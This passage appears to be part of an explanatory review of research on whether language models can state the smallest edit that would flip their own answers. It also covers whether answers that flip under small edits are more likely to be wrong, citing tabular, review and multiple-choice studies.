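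Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to measure how far such replies are from the smallest change. They gave seven language models three tasks with only a few features each:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
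- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

They collected each model's answer for every combination, which revealed its whole decision boundary. They then asked the model to change each case so that its answer would flip, and looked up what it had answered for the changed case. For $p$ features, the distance between two cases is

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range of feature } k}$$

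Suppose a model values a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor at under $1.5 million, and the smallest change that flips that valuation is an increase to 5,000 square feet. The area can range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is 2,000/9,500 divided by the number of features, four, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, the distance is 0.73, which is 0.67 more than the smallest change needed. OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price.

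The researchers asked for a change in two ways, once with no limit on its size and once specifying the smallest change that would work. These are averages over the seven models:

| Task | Any change: flipped | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: flipped | Smallest change: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

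With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always flipped their answers, but the changes were so large that they revealed little about the boundary. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models usually made one that was too small. The small overshoots in the last column cover only the changes that worked, which were mostly for cases already near the boundary. The models found the exact smallest change 3% of the time with no limit and 15% of the time when asked for it. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

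To find the cause, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its failed changes, 91% failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that it treated the task as a question about some other model and made no attempt to predict its own answers. Telling the model to predict its own answer at each step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

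### What newer studies add

That study used tables put into words. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on real film reviews and on sentence pairs, again asking each model for a minimal edit that would flip its own label. On reviews, the success rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

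These rates are much higher than in Mayne's smallest-change test, probably because the task is easier. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one by writing what any reader would call a positive review, but to move a house just past $1.5 million, it has to locate its own threshold. The largest Llama model's edits covered about 12% of a review and the largest Qwen model's about 22%. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked, so we can't tell from these figures how far the models overshot.

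Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. When they told the largest Qwen model to list the important words in a review before editing it, its edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But the share of edits that flipped its label fell from 94% to 83%.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested newer models, partly by asking them whether a given edit would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the edit would not change their answer.

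Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts flips. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score how much better a model does than such a fixed guess. The 18 models they compared beat the guess overall but were far from perfect, and some smaller models did better than several of the strongest ones. Training on such questions raised overall scores in three families of open models, but the researchers doubt that the trained models had gained special access to the causes of their own answers.

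A true statement about what would flip an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model has to decide whether "An animal is running outside" establishes that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. It wrongly answers yes, then correctly states that its answer would be no if the sentence were "A cat is running outside."

### Is an answer that flips easily more likely to be wrong?

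In image and tabular models, mistakes tend to lie close to the decision boundary, though the confidence score already captures most of this information. For language models, the most relevant tests use edits that should not affect the answer.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added typing errors, changing up to about 10% of the words. The questions covered seven tasks with set answer options. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points across six Qwen and Gemma models. In one case, removing accents changed Qwen3-14B's answer to 30,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 from 300 to a wrong option.

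For all six models, right answers turned wrong most often when the model had originally given its top two options similar probabilities. Small edits therefore tend to flip low-confidence answers, as they do with images. But this analysis covers only answers that were initially right, so it can't show whether wrong answers flip more easily. The researchers also fixed the number of edits in advance instead of looking for the smallest edit that would flip each answer.

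Average accuracy can stay the same even when answers flip, for example when an edit makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve cases in which a harmless edit to a multiple-choice science question turned a right answer wrong, but it selected them for that reason, so they don't show how common such flips are. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses agreement across rewordings of a question as a signal of confidence. This agreement reflects how often an answer changes, not how large an edit it takes to change it.

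Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a distance test in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. For each token in an answer, they take the list of internal numbers from which the model chose it and push those numbers in the direction that makes the token less likely. They record how large a push it takes before another token becomes more likely. A small neural network combines this with many other measurements to predict whether the answer is right. On exam questions, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was about 6 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

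This is evidence that internal stability contains useful information about correctness. But the distance is measured inside the network and does not correspond to any number of edited words. The small network also receives the model's original probabilities, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the distance adds.

An older experiment did compare distance with confidence directly. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, looked for outputs that flipped after a smaller change than was usual at their level of confidence. They then compared the number of errors among those outputs with the number that the confidence scores implied:

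$$\text{discovery ratio} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum (1 - \text{confidence})}$$

If 50 outputs each have a confidence of 80%, we should expect 10 errors. Finding 20 would give a ratio of 2 and show that distance had helped identify errors the confidence scores didn't predict. The ratio was about 2 for speech sounds but only about 1 for sentences from film summaries and reviews, so an unusually short distance was not a sign of extra errors in the text data. The text classifier's confidence scores were already fairly accurate, which left little for distance to add. The researchers also reduced each sentence to ten numbers, so they did not test word edits.

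As with image networks, a distance cutoff chosen for one model would probably not work for another. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, changed only the final layer that assigns the classes. This changed which nearby flips existed but left accuracy largely the same.

None of these studies measures whether answers that take more word changes to flip are more likely to be right, and perhaps no published study does. A good test would use only edits that preserve the meaning, and would compare texts of similar length for which the model was equally confident. If the lengths differed, the model's answer about a long review could seem more trustworthy than its answer about a short one just because the long review has more words to change.

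### Answers without labels

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where it is clear what counts as a flip. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice about a contract, then asks again with one word changed. The wording of the advice will probably change, and someone has to judge whether the advice itself has changed too.

Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one feature of the output that a program can check. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two of five versions of a short function. When the prompt also asked for three helper variables with names such as "for_", the model used a loop in all five, although it had predicted that the change would make no difference. This flip shows a change in how the model wrote the code, but doesn't show whether the code was correct.

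Khanmohammadi and colleagues included open-ended answers, but only to exam questions with known solutions, and they changed the model's internal numbers instead of the question. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise beyond tasks with two labels. The findings about edited text therefore do not extend to summaries, essays or advice, and a user who asks a chatbot what would have changed its advice has no good evidence that the reply is true.
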